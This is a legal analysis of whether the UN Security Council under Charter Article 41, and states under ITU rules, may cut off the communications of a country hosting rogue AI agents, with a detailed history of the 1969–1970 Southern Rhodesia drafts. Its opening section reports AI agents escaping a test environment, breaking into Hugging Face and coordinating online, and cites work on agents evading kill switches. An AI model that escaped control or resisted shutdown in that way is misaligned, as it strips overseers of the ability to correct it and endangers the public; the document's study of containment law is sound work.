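# Legal authority to cut off a state's communications under UN Charter Article 41 and ITU rules

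## The question and the two sets of rules

Rogue AI agents are AI systems that act, copy themselves or obtain resources outside the control of the people responsible for them. The computers they run on are in some country's territory. If the government of that country (the host state) could not or would not shut the agents down, other states might consider isolation, which means cutting all or nearly all electronic links between the host state and the rest of the world to keep the agents from spreading or attacking abroad. Whether they may lawfully do so depends mainly on two treaties. The UN Charter of 1945 lets the Security Council, a body of fifteen states whose decisions on peace and security can bind all UN members, order those members to interrupt communications with a country. The Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications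 and radio frequencies, lets each member state decide on its own to suspend telecommunication service.

The case is hypothetical, though less remote than it was a year ago. In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, 2026) reports that researchers were especially alarmed that runaway agents had reached the internet and, at least once, coordinated there. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, named three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI: it has a goal that its makers did not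 intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings leave it free to do so. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) quotes him as concluding that all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". On 23 September Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' developer was eventually known and had every reason to stop them. The hypothetical case goes a step further because it involves a government that refuses to act.

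### Proposals to cut networks against rogue AI

Several writers have discussed network shutdown as an emergency measure, mostly on a global or a domestic scale. The most detailed treatment is Vermeer (2025), *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, from the American research organisation RAND. It examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide: nuclear detonations in space to damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to compete with the rogue AI or hunt it down. Vermeer was sceptical about the shutdown because too many independent organisations run the internet and traffic has too many alternative routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from the machines it occupied without using the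 internet to coordinate the work.

Vermeer deliberately left out more localised measures, including the isolation of a single country, but two remarks in the analysis are relevant to it. Disabling the main exchange points and cable landings might cut off certain regions entirely, though it would never disconnect the whole world. If every large backbone carrier based in the United States withdrew its routes, the United States might become unreachable from the rest of the internet. So one country is easier to disconnect than the whole world, at least for whoever can direct the carriers concerned.

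Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, came closer to discussing isolation. The paper describes escalating responses to an AI that works against human control, from monitoring and isolating particular systems, through segmenting or shutting down networks, to cutting off power and industrial production. For accidents in which automated systems interact too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher proposed "circuit breakers", including "pre-negotiated protocols for cross-border infrastructure decoupling". These protocols require governments to agree in advance. Where they have not, Gruetzemacher saw a choice between coordination and "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty", but did not analyze the geopolitics further. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concentrates on non-emergency controls and treats emergency shutdown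 in an appendix.

A host government may also be willing to act but fail. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if the United States had to stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law. The authorities might struggle to find the hardware, and backup generators kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. There is little reason to expect a poorer state to do better. This makes it harder for other governments to tell whether a host state is defying them or needs help.

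Other states would also have to show that the agents are in the alleged host state. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President, after rogue agents had launched a global cyberattack. Attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, has warned of agents that nobody could stop. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarised CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* as a warning about agents that never stop, as distinct from agents that go rogue on a single task. If such agents can run indefinitely on machines inside the host state, isolating that state limits their reach but does not shut them down.

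These works are mainly about what is feasible. The Charter and the ITU treaties govern whether one group of states has the right to disconnect another.

### From a finding to a binding order

The Council's power to order isolation comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter (Articles 39 to 51). Before it can use its enforcement powers, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". For rogue agents, the most likely finding is a threat to the peace, because the other two fit attacks by one state on another much better than they fit a government's failure to control software.

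Once it has made the finding, the Council can either recommend measures or decide on them. Only a decision is binding, so if the Council recommends that states cut their links with the host state, each state remains free to keep them open.

Before choosing any coercive measure, the Council may also use Article 40 to call on the parties to comply with provisional measures meant to keep the situation from getting worse. In the AI case, it could call on the host state to disconnect the data centres concerned and admit foreign technicians within a few days. These measures do not affect the parties' legal rights or claims, but the Council must "duly take account" of a failure to comply, and a refusal would make it easier to argue for isolation later.

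The Council can use two forms of coercion. Article 41 covers measures without armed force and lists the interruption of communications among its examples. Article 42 covers action by air, sea or land forces, including blockade. The Council can turn to Article 42 if it considers that Article 41 measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it does not have to try them first.

Under Article 25, UN members "agree to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. This duty applies to states that voted against the resolution, states with no seat on the Council, and the host state itself if it belongs to the UN. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it.

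Cutting off a state's communications would break promises that states have made in other treaties. Article 38 of the ITU Constitution, for instance, obliges them to take the steps necessary for the "rapid and uninterrupted exchange of international telecommunications". Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's Charter duties prevail over conflicting duties under any other international agreement. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1992, after the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya relied on a 1971 treaty about crimes against aircraft to resist handing over two suspects, but the Council had meanwhile ordered it to comply with the demands for their surrender. The Court refused Libya interim protection because it found, provisionally, that the duty to carry out the Council's resolution overrode the older treaty. A carrier's home state could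 answer a complaint about lost telephone and internet service in the same way, provided the Council had ordered the cut.

Article 2(7) of the Charter keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The host state would probably object that whatever runs on computers in its territory is its own affair. That objection would be much weaker once the Security Council had made a finding under Article 39, so the main dispute would be over the finding.

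The same rules apply whether the danger is physical or digital. In *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, de Souza Dias (2021) noted that governments widely agree that the whole Charter applies to information technology. De Souza Dias also found little guidance in the Charter, UN practice or the literature on how the Council should use these powers against cyber incidents. The sequence of steps is clear enough, but there is hardly any precedent for applying it to software.

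### What the ITU does and whom it binds

The ITU is based in Geneva and grew out of a telegraph union that European states founded in 1865. It divides the radio spectrum among different uses, registers the frequencies and satellite orbits that countries take up, promotes common technical standards and helps poorer countries build networks. It does not run a network, and its functions do not include ordering companies to connect or disconnect anyone.

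The ITU's rules have three layers. The Constitution is the basic instrument, the Convention complements it, and the Administrative Regulations, which consist of the International Telecommunication Regulations and the Radio Regulations, rank below both. All three bind the member states, and the Constitution prevails over the other two if they conflict with it. Companies can join the ITU's technical work as "Sector Members", but only states vote at its treaty conferences.

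Under Article 6 of the ITU Constitution, a member state must follow these rules in the stations and offices it runs itself, if these handle international services or could interfere with another country's radio. It must also take the steps necessary to impose the rules on the operators it authorises. The ITU has no enforcement body for this. Under Article 39 of its Constitution (unrelated to Article 39 of the UN Charter), members inform one another of infringements and assist one another "as appropriate".

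The ITU clauses relevant to isolating a state are Article 34, which reserves each member's right to stop particular private communications, and Article 35, which reserves its right to suspend service with chosen countries. Both rights apply to traffic that the member itself handles. A government that suspends service must notify the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General, who has no say in the decision. Unlike a Security Council decision, neither clause can be used to require other states to do the same. If ten governments suspend service with the host state, traffic can still be routed through an eleventh country.

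### Who carries a country's traffic

The number of governments that would have to join depends on who owns the links. The internet consists of separately run networks that exchange traffic under agreements. Each network announces which addresses it can reach to its neighbours, which pass the announcement on. Backbone carriers with infrastructure in several countries connect networks that are not neighbours. Networks meet at exchange points, which number more than a thousand according to counts Vermeer collected. Undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of internet traffic between continents, and more than 600 were in service or planned in early 2025. Large content companies have also laid private cables. Satellite operators provide another path, which has far less capacity but is hard to block from the ground.

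Most of these owners and carriers are companies, which the UN Charter does not address. A Council decision binds UN members, who must turn it into an order under their own law. In the United States, the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 authorises the President to prohibit communications with a foreign country when the Council calls on the United States to apply measures it has decided on under Article 41. A country without such a law would need to pass one or find a power in its telecommunications licences or sanctions rules.

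The isolating states would have to act at the far end of each connection to the host state, which is under another government's authority. For an undersea cable, that means the country where the other end comes ashore, and perhaps also the countries where the cable's owners are incorporated. For a land line, it means the neighbour across the border, and for a satellite service, the state that licenses the operator. A remote island with one cable might lose nearly all its capacity if a single government decided to cut it off. A large country with many neighbours would stay connected unless all of them complied, and a neighbour that depends on it for trade or energy has strong reasons to comply slowly.

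### Three ways to cut a link

Governments can break a connection by ordering operators to stop service, interfering with a signal, or cutting a cable. The law treats these acts differently, even though their effects may look the same from inside the host state.

A government can order companies under its authority to stop service to the host state. The carriers then refuse that state's traffic, or stop passing on the announcements that make its networks reachable. The equipment stays intact, and the carriers can restore service quickly or make exceptions, such as for hospitals or for the technicians trying to remove the agents. Article 35 of the ITU Constitution describes this act, which fits most easily among the measures without armed force in Article 41 of the Charter.

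Interference means disrupting a transmission that its operator wants to continue, for example by jamming a satellite link with a stronger radio signal. Article 45 of the ITU Constitution forbids stations to cause harmful interference to the radio services of other members that operate by the rules. Article 48 leaves states "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", but requires these installations to take measures against harmful interference "so far as possible". Jamming can also spill over into neighbouring countries. Forged routing announcements would have a similar effect to jamming, diverting or blocking the host state's traffic without any operator's consent, but Article 45 does not cover them because it protects only radio.

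Cutting a cable damages property that often belongs to companies from several countries, and it can interrupt service to states outside the dispute. If a government disconnects a cable at a landing station on its own soil, the act differs little from an order to stop service. But if its navy cuts the same cable in the host state's waters, it acts inside another state's territory, and the operation may well count as a use of armed force. The isolating states would then need Article 42, or some justification outside Chapter VII, since Article 41 covers only measures "not involving the use of armed force".

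## What Article 41 allows the Council to interrupt

Article 41 lets the Council decide which measures short of armed force should "give effect to its decisions" and call upon UN members to apply them. These measures can include breaking off diplomatic relations and completely or partly interrupting economic relations, transport by rail, sea and air, and "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The internet did not exist in 1945, so the Council's power to disconnect a state from it depends on how broadly these words are read.

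### From the League Covenant to the Charter

The forerunner of Article 41 is Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. If a League member went to war in breach of its promise to try peaceful settlement first, Article 16 treated this as an act of war against all the other members. They undertook to end trade and financial relations with it at once, to forbid "all intercourse" between their nationals and its nationals, and to prevent "financial, commercial or personal intercourse" between its nationals and those of every other country, League member or not. A ban on personal intercourse would naturally cover letters, telegrams and telephone calls, but the article did not name any of them.

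Wright (1945), in *The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals and the League of Nations Covenant*, compared the Covenant with the plan for a new organisation that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China had agreed at Dumbarton Oaks in October 1944. League sanctions had applied only once a state had resorted to war, and each member presumably judged for itself whether this had happened. Under the new plan, the Security Council would make the judgement, a threat to the peace would be enough, and members would have to apply the measures the Council chose. The plan also contained the list of means of communication that is now in Article 41. Wright, a professor of international law, concluded a month before the San Francisco conference that the Council's measures could extend to a "blockade of communications in whole or in part".

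The change of wording matters for software because the Covenant referred to dealings between nationals of different countries, and an AI agent has no nationality. The Dumbarton Oaks text and Article 41 refer instead to the channels of communication, so they apply whether a person or a program sends the traffic.

The San Francisco conference turned the plan into the Charter between April and June 1945. *Texts of Dumbarton Oaks Proposals, Amendments of Sponsoring Powers* (1945), a compilation for the conference's committee on enforcement, includes an amendment to this paragraph from Mexico. Mexico wanted the Council to act only after a prior decision of the General Assembly, where all members sit and none has a veto. The amendment concerned who should decide and did not change the list of communications. It failed, and the list passed into the Charter word for word. This suggests that the list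 was uncontroversial, but it is poor evidence of how broadly the delegates understood it.

The Dumbarton Oaks text used "severance" for economic relations, while the Charter uses "interruption" for both economic relations and communications. The four sponsoring governments also added words that limited the Council's choice of measures to those in the two paragraphs that became Articles 41 and 42. A binding cut in communications therefore has to fit under one article or the other.

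### Decisions and calls

The word "may" leaves the choice to the Council. Even after finding a threat to the peace, it can leave a country's links alone or choose trade measures instead. Because the measures have to give effect to a decision, an order to disconnect the host state would normally accompany some other demand, most obviously that its government shut the agents down. The Council's 1992 resolution on the Lockerbie bombing, for example, banned flights and arms sales to enforce the demand that Libya hand over the two suspects.

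The phrase "call upon" is harder to interpret. In Council resolutions it usually introduces a request that states are free to decline, as Wood and Sthoeger explain in their 2022 chapter *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*. But the International Court of Justice accepted in its 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia that it can also introduce an order. The Court determined whether a resolution was binding by looking at its wording, the debate that led to it and the Charter provisions the Council had invoked.

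The Charter's use of "call upon" supports the stronger reading. Article 44, which the drafters added at Canada's suggestion, refers to "calling upon" a member to provide troops "in fulfilment of its obligations", according to the Yearbook of the United Nations for 1946–47. Wright took the same phrase in the 1944 plan to mean "direct".

When a resolution is loosely worded, Council members can disagree about what they have done. In 1947 the Council called upon the parties fighting in Indonesia to stop. The United States held that the Council had used Article 40, on provisional measures, and had therefore bound the parties, but other members denied that it had used Article 40 at all. In dealing with Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, the Council avoided this problem by stating that it was acting to "make mandatory" the suspension that the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted.

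A resolution that "decides" that all states shall stop service to the host state binds every UN member. One that merely "calls upon" them to stop may also bind them if the context is clear enough, but reluctant governments could argue that it is only advice. If a few governments acted on that argument, they could keep the host state online.

### Complete, partial and temporary cuts

The Council's flight bans show what a partial interruption can look like. A United Nations study of the Council's practice from 1985 to 1999 describes several of them. In 1999 the Council required all states to refuse take-off and landing to aircraft that the Taliban owned, leased or operated. It exempted humanitarian flights, including those for the pilgrimage to Mecca, if a Council committee approved them. Its 1994 ban on air traffic with Haiti covered flights in general, not just one group's aircraft, but exempted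 regularly scheduled passenger services.

Both models would work for networks. The Council could cut off particular operators or data centres in the host state, or it could cut everything except, for example, links to hospitals and to the technicians dealing with the agents. A selective cut would make sense if the agents were confined to known machines. If they could move freely between machines inside the country, they would soon find a connection the order had missed, so the case for a complete interruption would be much stronger.

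Wood and Sthoeger find no time limit in Article 41. They contrast it with Article 40, whose measures are provisional by definition, and point out that the Council has imposed indefinite measures without states disputing its right to do so. The Council could therefore isolate the host state until the agents were gone, without fixing a date. The word "interruption" suggests something that can resume, particularly next to the "severance" of diplomatic relations in the same sentence, but diplomatic relations can resume too. The word is a stronger argument against destroying equipment, which is hard to describe as interrupting a service.

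### Why the list is open

The words "may include" indicate that the Council can go beyond the examples. The leading authority is a 1995 decision of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the Council had created two years earlier. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial there, argued that the Council had no power to set up a court, because the examples in Article 41 are economic and political measures, none resembling a tribunal. The Appeals Chamber disagreed. It treated the list as illustrative and held that Article 41 requires only that a measure not involve the use of force. It said the choice of means belonged to the Council, which had "wide discretionary powers".

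The judges' reading has held up, although they were not ideal authorities because their own court depended on the answer. The tribunal for Rwanda also adopted it, and Wood and Sthoeger report that member states have not challenged the legality of the two tribunals since the Council set them up. The Council has also used its powers for other measures that Article 41 does not mention, such as a commission to compensate victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The Appeals Chamber added that the Charter limits the Council's powers, and those limits would affect what an isolation resolution could contain.

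For the AI case, *Tadić* provides a fallback. Even if the internet were not a "means of communication", telling carriers to stop service would still be a measure without armed force, which is all the tribunal's reading requires. The decision also helps with steps that are not quite interruptions of communication, such as having states stop renting computing power to customers in the host state or suspend the host state's internet domain names.

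### Whether the internet is included

Treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The ordinary meaning of Article 41 strongly supports including the internet. The article's list runs from railways to radio, so "communication" covers the regular ways of moving people, goods and messages between countries, and "other" leaves room for ways that the drafters did not name. The internet moves messages, and much of it also falls under the named items because it reaches phones and satellites by radio and crosses oceans by cable, as telegrams did. De Souza Dias likewise stresses that cyberspace consists of ordinary physical equipment on land, at sea and in space.

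Article 41's phrase "other means of communication" can probably cover technology that did not exist in 1945, because courts tend to give a general term in a treaty of indefinite duration its current meaning. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that a right to navigate for purposes of "commerce", in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, covered carrying tourists. "Other means of communication" is at least as general a term. The Court took a similar approach in 1996, when it found that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. De Souza Dias extends that reasoning to the rest of the Charter and to digital technology.

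The purpose of Article 41 leads to the same conclusion. The article lets the Council put pressure on a state without using armed force. If it covered the telegraph but not the network that replaced it, the Council's peaceful options would have shrunk as technology advanced, and the Council would have had to turn to force sooner.

Some governments want evidence that states have accepted a given rule of international law for cyberspace in particular before it is applied there. They have raised this about duties to respect other states' sovereignty, but they do not dispute that the Charter applies. A more serious objection to using Article 41 against the internet is that cutting it does far more damage than cutting the telegraph ever did, because banks, hospitals and power companies rely on the same links. But Article 41 also allows the Council to interrupt economic relations completely, which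 can do comparable damage. The objection is best understood as one about how much harm the Council may inflict on a population by any means.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, supports a broad reading of Article 41. Under its Rule 76, once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it may authorise non-forceful measures, including cyber operations. If the Council considers those inadequate, it may decide on forceful measures, which can also include cyber measures. The term "cyber operations" is broader than an order to stop service and could cover intrusions into the host state's networks to block traffic or disable the agents directly.

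The 2021 paper by de Souza Dias is specifically about the Council and cyber incidents, but it does not discuss cutting a state's links, so it leaves open when disconnection would be a suitable response and how the Council should design it. It groups the possible measures under dispute settlement and fact-finding, general rules, technical assistance, new institutions and cooperation. Its closest reference to disconnection is "emergency shutdown systems", which it mentions among technical safeguards.

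De Souza Dias thinks the Council could address technology companies directly, and notes that on one view its resolutions can bind them. If that view is right, the Council could order the large backbone carriers to drop the host state's traffic without waiting for each government to pass its own order. Relying on this alone would be unwise, because carriers hold their licences from governments, and a company that received conflicting instructions from the Council and its own regulator would probably follow the regulator.

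### Where Article 42 begins

Wood and Sthoeger take the view that only Article 42 allows the Council to decide on the use of force. The Charter does not define "armed force", so the character of an act has to determine which article covers it. It seems reasonable to ask whether armed forces are acting against another state, and whether the act destroys property or endangers people. On that approach, cutting a country's links might fall under either article, depending on how the isolating states do it.

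An order to switch off service falls under Article 41, since the text gives almost exactly that example. Wright's phrase "blockade of communications" could mislead, because Article 42 lists blockade among military operations. The San Francisco delegates associated the word with armed forces. The Philippines included subjecting another nation to "a naval, land or air blockade" in its definition of aggression, one of those collected in *Texts of Dumbarton Oaks Proposals, Amendments of Sponsoring Powers*. Neither its list nor Bolivia's longer one mentioned stopping mail, telegraph or radio service. Disconnecting a host state would not become a use of armed force even if that state called it a digital blockade.

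It is harder to say whether Article 41 covers jamming. A transmitter on the isolating state's own soil that drowns out a satellite signal breaks nothing, and the link recovers when the transmitter goes off, which favours treating jamming as an Article 41 measure. But the equipment and the people running it will often be military, and jamming overrides the satellite operator's wishes instead of regulating a company at home. De Souza Dias notes a similar uncertainty about attacks that overload a computer system and stop it working without physical damage. Lawyers disagree about whether these can amount to an "armed attack", the threshold for self-defence. That threshold is higher than a use of force, so even if such attacks clearly fell below it, this would not settle whether jamming belongs under Article 41. The answer would also depend on what the signal was for. Jamming that disabled air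 navigation and brought down an airliner would look much more like force than jamming that blocked a data service.

Whether disconnecting a cable falls under Article 41 or Article 42 depends mostly on where and how it is done. Disconnection at a landing station in an isolating state's own territory falls under Article 41, and a naval cut in the host state's waters falls under Article 42. Even if technicians sawed through the cable on their own state's territory, the damage would raise questions of property and compensation, but it would not be a use of armed force against another state. A naval cut on the high seas lies in between. It invades nobody's territory, but a military unit still destroys property to coerce a state, so the isolating states would take a considerable risk by relying on Article 41.

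The Council can avoid much of this uncertainty if its members agree. It need not use its powers in a fixed order. The San Francisco conference understood this when it approved what became Article 40, and Wood and Sthoeger show that the Council has since combined measures under different articles in one resolution. The Council often does not name the article it is acting under. The United Nations study found only two resolutions between 1985 and 1999 that expressly mentioned Article 41, although the Council took many Article 41 measures in those years.

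The Council does have to make clear whether it is permitting force, because ordering an embargo and authorising ships to enforce it are separate steps. In 1966, for instance, it called upon Britain to stop, by force if necessary, tankers bound for the port of Beira with oil for Southern Rhodesia. If a resolution only ordered states to stop service to the host state, and a neighbouring state kept a cable open, other states could not rely on that resolution to send a ship to cut the cable.

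## Southern Rhodesia, 1969 and 1970: the drafts that would have cut communications

In 1969 and 1970, the Security Council voted on draft resolutions that would have ordered all UN members to cut communications with Southern Rhodesia, the British colony that is now Zimbabwe. The 1969 draft did not get enough votes, and the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed the 1970 draft.

A white minority had run the colony's internal affairs since 1923. On 11 November 1965 its government, led by Ian Smith, declared independence without Britain's consent to put off majority rule. The country had about 200,000 white and 4.5 million black inhabitants. The UN Security Council imposed binding sanctions on selected goods in 1966. In resolution 253 of May 1968 it extended them to almost all trade and required members to stop their airlines from flying there, but letters, telegrams and telephone calls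 still got through.

A good deal of trade also continued. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1969, the Security Council's sanctions committee found that South Africa and Portugal, the colonial ruler of neighbouring Mozambique, had done nothing to apply resolution 253. Other countries had breached it by trading about £44 million in goods with Rhodesia in 1968. Portugal told the UN that it had doubts about the Council's resolutions and had sent seven notes asking for clarification. Since nobody had replied, it felt free to take no position, and two Portuguese airlines kept flying to Rhodesia.

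### The June 1969 draft

On 6 June 1969 sixty governments asked the UN Security Council for stronger measures. Council members Algeria, Nepal, Pakistan, Senegal and Zambia then proposed a draft resolution (S/9270). Paragraph 3 began with the word "Decides", so it would have been binding if adopted. It would have required all UN members to sever economic and other relations with the Smith government at once, including rail, sea and air transport and "postal, telephonic and wireless communications and other means of communication".

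This closely follows the list in Article 41, except that Article 41 does not mention the telephone. The sponsors evidently thought the article covered it anyway, and a drafter today would have to make the same assumption about the internet.

The communications clause was part of a larger plan. Four of the five sponsors told the Council that sanctions should now include everything in Article 41 and should extend to South Africa and Portugal. Zambia also wanted the Council to be ready to use force under Article 42. The draft itself urged Britain to take all necessary measures, including force, to end the rebellion, and it applied the trade bans to South Africa and Mozambique. A government could therefore oppose the draft for reasons unrelated to the communications clause.

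The statements before the vote on 24 June support this. At the UN Security Council's *Fourteen Hundred and Eighty-First Meeting* (1969), China's only stated reservation was about extending sanctions to Rhodesia's neighbours. Spain thought the draft shifted responsibility from Britain to other states. It asked for separate votes on three paragraphs and was prepared to vote for the rest. Neither country objected to cutting communications. The sponsors insisted on a single vote on the whole text, although Spain's support might have given them a majority.

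The draft received eight of the nine votes it needed, so no veto was necessary. At the UN Security Council's *1533rd Meeting* (1970) the following March, US ambassador Charles Yost recalled that the United States and six other members had been unable to support it. At the same meeting, Pakistan, which had since left the Council, urged members to reconsider the 1969 proposals, including the break in postal, telephone and wireless links.

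### How the 1970 draft reached nine votes

The Council was meeting again because Smith's government had declared a republic at the beginning of March 1970. Britain proposed a short resolution telling states not to recognise it. Burundi, Nepal, Sierra Leone, Syria and Zambia thought this far too little, and on 11 March they submitted their own draft, S/9696. It took over the main elements of the 1969 text. Four of its paragraphs caused most of the trouble:

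- In paragraph 5 the sponsors condemned Britain's persistent refusal to use force to end the rebellion.
- Paragraph 6 would have severed postal, telegraphic and wireless communications, along with transport.
- In paragraph 8 they condemned the help that Portugal, South Africa and "other imperialist Powers" gave to the Smith government, and demanded that South African troops leave.
- Paragraph 9 would have applied the sanctions to South Africa and Portugal as well.

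The Council voted on 17 March, after a long argument over whether to postpone the vote. The UN Security Council's *Fifteen Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1970) records that Lord Caradon, the British ambassador, asked for a one-day delay so that members could consider a compromise that Finland was preparing. Yost supported the delay because he had learned that some members might change their position on S/9696 if the sponsors dropped certain paragraphs, and his instructions from Washington did not cover that case. The sponsors replied that everyone had had the draft for days. The Council rejected the adjournment, and then rejected Yost's request for a half-hour break by the same vote.

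| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjourn to the next day | 6 | 7 | 2 | Failed |
| Suspend for half an hour | 6 | 7 | 2 | Failed |
| British draft on non-recognition | 5 | 0 | 10 | Failed |
| S/9696, paragraph 8 | 7 | 0 | 8 | Deleted |
| S/9696, paragraph 9 | 7 | 0 | 8 | Deleted |
| S/9696 without paragraphs 8 and 9 | 9 | 2 | 4 | Vetoed |
| Resolution 277 (18 March) | 14 | 0 | 1 | Adopted |

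Spain again asked for separate votes, this time on paragraphs 8 and 9, and the sponsors agreed. Each paragraph got only seven votes, from the five sponsors, Poland and the Soviet Union, and was dropped. Spain and China then joined those seven states in voting for the rest of the draft, giving it the nine votes it needed. Colombia, Finland, France and Nicaragua abstained. The draft still failed because two permanent members, Britain and the United States, voted against it, the United States casting its first veto.

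Caradon complained that the sponsors had struck a bargain to force him to veto. Zambia's minister, Nkama, more or less agreed the next day, when he told the Council with some pride that the African and Asian members had managed "to outwit" the two big powers.

The nine votes matter to the question of isolation because 60 per cent of the Council, including two permanent members (the Soviet Union and China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held), voted for a binding order to cut a territory's communications. They were voting on a package, and China had planned to abstain on paragraph 5 if anyone asked for a separate vote on it, but China announced no such reservation about paragraph 6.

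### Why the United States voted against

Yost explained his vote on two grounds, and gave neither priority over the other.

One was the use of force. Yost read paragraph 5 as an implied call for Britain to go to war, and said the United States could not support a text that condemned Britain for declining to do so. He had earlier called Caradon's account of the British position convincing. Caradon had argued that Britain had kept no army in Rhodesia since 1923, so using force there would mean invading a country in the middle of a continent, with no way of knowing where the fighting would end. At the UN Security Council's *Fifteen Hundred and Thirty-Fifth Meeting* (1970), the day after the veto, Yost added that the demand was improper, because the UN should hardly recommend starting a war, and futile, because everyone knew Britain would refuse.

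He also had several objections to the cut in communications and transport. The United States had just closed its consulate in Salisbury, the Rhodesian capital, on the assumption that Americans in the country could still contact home and reach consulates elsewhere in Africa. Paragraph 6 would have taken away their communications and their means of leaving. He said many of them were there only to relieve suffering among the black majority.

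He also objected to the measure in principle, arguing that cutting off channels of information was not an appropriate way to deal with a political problem. He said the United States had not broken off communications even at the worst points in its relations with other countries. It still had a postal service "even with North Korea and North Viet-Nam", although American troops were fighting North Vietnam at the time.

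He also thought a cut would not have "any decisive effect" on the Smith government and would not help the oppressed majority. On 18 March he suggested that Smith might even welcome it, since the UN would be helping him by "bringing down an iron curtain around its people", and black and white inhabitants alike would lose access to news from outside.

It is hard to say which ground decided the American vote, because nobody asked for separate votes on paragraphs 5 and 6. On 18 March Yost also had serious doubts about a ban on road and rail transport, partly because of its effect on Americans in Rhodesia, but he said he would abstain on that paragraph if the Council voted on it separately. This is some evidence that the communications clause alone might have led to an abstention. However, he had called the break in communications an extreme measure, and he never described the transport ban so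 strongly.

The British veto would have defeated the draft in any case. In public, Caradon mainly defended Britain's decisions not to send an army and not to wage economic war on the whole of southern Africa. Before the vote, he said only that his government could not support a number of the draft's provisions. But Terence, the ambassador of Burundi, reported that in private talks Britain had also argued against a complete break in communications because there were missionaries and other blameless citizens in Rhodesia. Both vetoing governments therefore disliked the cut, but each also had another reason to vote no, so it is incomplete to describe the episode as a veto of a communications blackout.

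### How the sponsors answered

The sponsors hardly tried to refute Yost on communications. Nicol, the ambassador of Sierra Leone, spoke for all five and said they sympathised with the American position, but they did not think it should decide the matter. After four years of debate, he said, the sponsors would not let the region's few million Europeans hold them "to ransom" for ever. He was less accommodating on force. He said that he had never heard of a peaceful rebellion, and that the sponsors were condemning Britain's refusal to act rather than Britain itself.

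Terence gave the fullest answer on the harm to innocent people. He accepted that humanitarian considerations counted and that the sponsors could not demand the sacrifice of human beings. But he argued that the Council had to choose between two evils. Cutting communications would impose hardship on blameless people, both black and white, while inaction would leave about five million people under minority rule. He thought the hardship was the lesser evil, and that it would eventually benefit everyone in the country.

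This argument is reasonable if the cut would help to bring the government down. Yost had denied that it would, and he made the stronger case on effectiveness. None of the sponsors explained how losing post and telephones would make Smith give way, and the later speakers on 18 March did not address the point about the iron curtain.

The same objection has less force against isolating a state that hosts rogue AI agents. Cutting Rhodesia's communications was meant to put pressure on its government, and a determined government might not yield. Isolating a host state would mainly contain the agents, who could not use a severed connection whatever the government thought. But containment requires a much more complete cut than pressure does. A trade embargo that stops two thirds of a country's exports still hurts. If the 1970 draft had passed without paragraphs 8 and 9, South Africa and Portugal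 would have had a duty to cut their links with Rhodesia but would have faced no sanctions for keeping them open, and they were already ignoring resolution 253. Two neighbours that kept their links open would be enough to keep a host state's agents online.

Yost's concern for foreigners and for the flow of information carries over to the AI case almost unchanged.

### What resolution 277 cut instead

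On the morning of 18 March the sponsors of the rival drafts met the Council's president, and by the end of the afternoon the Council had adopted a revised version of Finland's text as resolution 277. Fourteen members voted for it, and Spain abstained, mainly because it thought the text was too lenient toward Britain.

Paragraph 9 required UN members to sever at once all "diplomatic, consular, trade, military and other relations" with the Smith government, and to interrupt any existing means of transport to and from the country. The Council had already dealt with air traffic in 1968, so Caradon took the transport clause to mean roads and railways. He and Yost accepted it on the understanding that the humanitarian exceptions in resolution 253 would still apply. The Council also called for the suspension of any membership that Southern Rhodesia held in the UN's specialised agencies, which include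 the ITU. Suspension from the ITU would have denied it a say in making telecommunication rules, but would not have cut off its telephone service.

Resolution 277 did not order states to cut post, telephone, telegraph or radio links, and its words "other relations" are better read as not covering them. The wider reading has some support, because the sponsors of the 1969 draft had listed communications as one kind of "economic and other relations". But in resolution 277 the Council gave transport a clause of its own and did not do the same for communications. Yost also repeated his objection to cutting communications shortly before he voted in favour, and nobody suggested that he was voting for such a cut. Governments could safely assume that their post offices and telephone companies were free to continue these services.

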